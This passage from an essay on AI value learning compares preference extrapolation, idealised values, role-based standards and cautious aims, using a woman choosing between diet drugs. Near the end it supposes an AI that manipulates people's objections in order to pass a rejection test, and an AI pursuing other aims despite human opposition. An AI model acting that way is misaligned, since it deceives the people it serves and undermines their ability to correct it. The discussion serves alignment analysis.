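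This is the most practical of the proposals for extending what an AI knows about someone, and it doesn't depend on any one view of goals. But the chain of reasons has to end in things the person values for their own sake, and the AI has to learn those another way. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether, if someone smokes only because they wrongly think it is harmless, an AI should help them smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the truth.

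### If values come from reflection

On the reflective view, the AI should ask Nina. She says that she wants to eat well, so it recommends the first drug. But people are often wrong about why they want things, and Nina may not have thought much about her diet. The AI could therefore try to work out what she would say if she knew more or had thought for longer, which is called preference extrapolation.

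Wei Dai suggested to Shah that an AI could learn a person's values in two stages. It would first learn how the person wants their life to go while they are still working out their values, which might include having a safe and supportive place to think and other people to talk to. The AI would then predict lives of this kind and learn the person's values only from those. Shah pointed out that the proposal treats anything people do as a possible mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Wei Dai replied that what he says about this is almost certainly mistaken too. He said he wants to be free from manipulation only because he doesn't know how to let an AI argue with him about his values safely. Shah still thought the method might come close enough to produce a great future.

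Many philosophers would go further and say that the improved person's attitudes make things valuable for the actual person. Carlsmith had leaned towards this position, but in *On the limits of idealized values* he worries that it is circular, indeterminate and too passive. There are many ways to idealise someone, and it is hard to choose between them without relying on the values the idealisation was supposed to supply. He imagines being able to create either the world that a vastly enhanced version of himself would like most or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. The puppies seem a fairly safe choice, because he can already see their appeal.

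The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise at all. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if Nina's answers make something valuable for her, it is unclear why she should be well informed before she gives them. A defender can reply that Nina herself wants to make well-informed decisions. This is a good reply, but it gives her wishes about how to decide more authority than her other wishes, including the one for crisps, and Carlsmith doubted that wishes about how to decide deserve it.

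The drugs show how much depends on which changes count as improvements. Suppose the AI predicts what Nina would say after a year on each of them. On the first, she is glad to be rid of the craving, and on the second, she is glad to have stopped worrying and can't see why she ever did. Each future Nina endorses the drug she took, so the AI can't use their answers to choose between the drugs. It might do better to count only the changes that Nina would accept in advance. That would include learning how much salt is in crisps, and it would exclude the second drug if she is horrified by the idea of no longer caring about her health.

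This rule gives no answer when the present person has no settled view of a change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish people who learn new facts from people whose values change, perhaps because they take up an art or adopt a new way of life. The later values are no better informed than the earlier ones, so we can't choose between them by appealing to better information. The debate about boredom also suggested that even plain argument might lead the same person to different values.

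### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that people first judge options by separate values, such as beauty or health, then weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide. Preferences are the result of this process, which sometimes doesn't produce one. A person choosing between risking poverty in a democratic country and living securely in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. A utility function must give each option a number, so it can't represent this.

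*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a preference ranking doesn't record why the person holds it. Engineers can try to filter out preferences that come from addiction or pressure, but to recognise them they need ideas about what makes a good life, which the preferences don't contain.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI with standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. They argue that much current training already works this way. Raters usually judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally like it. The standard for a general assistant would be the conduct of a good assistant, which admits that it may be wrong about what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them, and lets their values grow without steering them.

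A good assistant would tell Nina what each drug does, mention that the second would change what she cares about, and leave the decision to her. It wouldn't need to know her true utility function. An advantage of relying on a standard for good assistance is that people can debate it in public and revise it. But whoever sets the standard has to settle some of the same questions. If Nina asks for the second drug after a bad week, the assistant has to judge whether to help at once or suggest that she wait, and two reasonable standards could differ on which it should do.

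### Where the train lines divide

In ordinary life, the differences between these proposals would often be hard to notice. Alexander explains why on Slate Star Codex, using happiness as an example. Scandinavian countries come top when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask whether life is meaningful. A child learns the word "happiness" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain, which don't determine whether it means rating your life highly or feeling good. Two children may therefore learn slightly different concepts but agree so often that they never notice.

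A small difference between two measures can be harmless even under heavy optimisation. Suppose an AI chooses the best of a million options by one measure of happiness, and a second measure has a correlation of 0.9 with it. If both are normally distributed, the chosen option will on average be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean on the first measure and about 4.4 on the second, so someone who cares about the second measure loses little.

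Alexander moved from this picture to his map of train lines because he thought that moral outlooks diverge far more. Suppose x measures health, safety and other things that everyone wants, on a scale from 0 to 10, and y measures how far the world has moved towards engineered pleasure (positive) or endless worship (negative). One outlook scores the world as x + y and another as x − y. In every situation people have known, y has stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, so the two scores have never differed by more than 0.2. Now suppose an AI can push y as far as 100 in either direction. If it maximises the first score, that score reaches 110 and the second is −90.

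The lines can also divide within one person. By his own moral intuitions, Alexander should follow the Red Line and the Green Line together, so he finds both destinations repugnant. Nina could be in the same position. She wants to enjoy her food, stay healthy and make up her own mind, and on most evenings similar meals would satisfy all three wants. An AI with enough power over her body could give her unbroken pleasure, keep her alive for centuries on a drip, or have her reflect on her diet indefinitely. Each would take one of her wants to an extreme, and she would presumably refuse all three.

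### Do modest aims survive?

Nina would refuse all three, which suggests a simpler aim. Perhaps an AI doesn't need to know which line is right if it can avoid outcomes people clearly reject. Armstrong uses this idea to defend even a crude version of his utility function. He imagines an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can easily see that nearly everyone would reject this outcome, so a very intelligent AI could see it too. De Font-Reaulx likewise thinks an AI could easily infer people's attitude to an unprecedented catastrophe, because the catastrophe would ruin so much else they care about.

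In the example with x and y, a cautious AI could judge each world by whichever outlook scores it lower. The lower score is x minus the size of y, which is highest when x is 10 and y is 0. Both outlooks then score the world at 10, whereas maximising one outlook alone would produce a world that scores 110 on that outlook and −90 on the other. The AI doesn't need to discover which outlook is correct, or whether either is.

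Steiner similarly wants value learners to respect a broad range of interpretations of human values and to be wary of pushing the world far from familiar conditions. A commenter on Alexander's essay likewise advised people to stick to things that at least a few moral systems agree are good. Another thought this rule was excellent for everyone now alive, since none of us can remake the world, but problematic for a being that could.

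The rule gets harder to follow as an AI becomes more powerful. Suppose an AI could stop people from ageing. Doing so would take the world far from anything people have known, but doing nothing would let billions of people die whom it could have saved, and many of them would clearly reject that. Doing nothing is safe for an agent that has little effect either way, but this AI has no option that everyone accepts.

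Caution also protects only the outlooks the AI has taken into account. If some quantity z that nobody listed matters under a third outlook, the cautious AI will sacrifice any amount of z for a slightly higher x. And Armstrong's argument assumes that the AI is trying to follow human preferences. An AI with a different aim could recognise that people would hate an outcome and still bring it about.

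An AI could also pass the test by changing what people reject. After a year on the second drug, Nina no longer objects to a diet of crisps, so the rule has to count the objections people had before the AI influenced them. But people sometimes drop an objection for good reasons, as landowners might have done once they saw what aeroplanes were for, and the rule has to allow for such changes too. This is a milder form of the problem of choosing the right improvement, because the AI only needs to recognise clear cases of manipulation and doesn't have to decide which of two honest changes of mind is better.

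Modest aims for value learning can therefore still work when human values are quite indeterminate, if the AI's power is limited and people can still correct it. Nina's assistant can refuse to slip a drug into her tea without a theory of what she really wants. But an AI that had to decide whether anyone should grow old would need much more than a list of things people reject.
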